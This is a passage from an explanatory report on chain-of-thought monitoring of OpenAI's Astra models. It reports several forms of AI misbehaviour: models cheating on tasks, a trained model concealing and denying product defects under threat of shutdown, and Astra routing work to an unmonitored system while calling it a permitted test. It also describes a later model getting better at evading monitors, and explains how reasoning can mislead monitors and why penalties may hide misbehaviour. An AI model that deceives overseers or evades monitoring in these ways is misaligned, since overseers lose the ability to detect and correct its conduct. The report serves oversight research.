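A model that can change its reasoning on request can distort measurements of its monitorability. The monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of monitorability for Astra than for a model without this ability.

### Possible causes other than a penalty

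OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's reasoning was under no significant direct grading pressure, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain its greater control over that reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew during reinforcement learning, and it was correlated with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. A more capable model may need to write less, which would fit the tests where the gap closed at equal lengths but explains the others less well.

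Ordinary rewards can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even when they don't grade the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this in models trained on rewards that differed from the stated goal. The monitor mostly failed by missing cheating, because the reasoning looked consistent with the intended goal. It did better when the reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the answer. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised g-mean² by only 0.09 to 0.12 on average.

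Training a model on documents about monitors can have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that researchers had trained on documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a chain-of-thought monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected the concealment. These documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward acted on the reasoning, but the model's reasoning still became harder to read. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations where there was one. The monitor caught 39.5% of those denials, so it missed a denial in about a third of all conversations where there was a defect.

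Redwood points to two more ways training could affect a model's reasoning. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit uninformative reasoning. Rewards that apply only to a model's final outputs can also change how it reasons. Redwood considers it quite plausible that either effect matters more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

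Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these factors contributed to Astra's decline. Evidence that a model has greater control over its reasoning also can't replace a direct measurement of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two properties across 12 models and found that their relationship varied with the instruction and the type of monitorability test.

### When reasoning misleads the monitor

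Giving a monitor more information can also make it miss more violations. In a security simulation, the AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, examine records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the log of actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame reports these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 and notes that the card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result.

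If the monitor judged the same records once in each condition, there must have been at least 37 records, because no smaller number gives miss rates that round to 19% and 51%. With 37 records, the monitor would have missed 7 in the first condition and 19 in the second. The 32-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it unless many of the records came from a few similar runs.

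The missing false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. The monitor's sensitivity fell from 81% to 49%. If its specificity rose from 60% to 99%, its g-mean² would have stayed at about 0.49. In that case, the monitor would have become less likely to flag anything, and a lower threshold might recover many of the missed violations. If specificity stayed the same or fell, the reasoning made the monitor worse at telling violations from acceptable work.

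One plausible reason is that the reasoning contained innocent explanations for suspicious actions. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra sent work to an unmonitored system while describing the change as a permitted test, and a full-context monitor did not flag it. The Institute also suggests that related models may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which the Institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

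The result doesn't justify discarding the reasoning, since full-context monitors did much better on average than action-only ones in OpenAI's monitorability tests. A developer could run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without, and escalate a case if either run flags it. This approach would have missed at most 19% of violations in the Institute's simulation, but it would require more computation and raise at least as many false alarms as either run alone.

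### Keeping the signal out of the reward

When the monitor is kept out of the reward, cheating that it detects still earns reward, so the model may cheat more often. Undeserved rewards have the most effect on hard tasks, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests that the model's reasoning may also become less informative, even though the monitor is not part of the reward.

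A developer can avoid much of this by using the flags to find the loophole and then repairing the task. If the model subverts a coding test, the developer can fix the test so that the cheat no longer passes. The fix works whether or not the model mentions the cheat in its reasoning. This takes more work than an automatic penalty, and some loopholes are hard to close, but training puts less pressure on the model to change its written reasoning. The developer could also penalise flagged actions without showing the grader any reasoning, though Redwood's point about rewards on outputs applies to that too.

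Training specifically for monitorability may undo some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, further training of the model that concealed defects made it disclose them more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining denials. The denials before and after this training differ, so the higher catch rate could be partly because the remaining ones were easier to catch. Any such method also optimises the reasoning, so a developer would need to test the result with monitors and tasks not used in the training.

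On present evidence, keeping these flags out of the reward is sensible for frontier models. A penalty would remove some misbehaviour but could hide much of the rest, leaving the developer with less evidence that the penalty was a mistake. Keeping the flags out of the reward helps less as reasoning becomes uninformative for other reasons, so OpenAI is also investigating activation monitors and training methods that make models easier to monitor without encouraging concealment.

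In September, OpenAI said it would not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.
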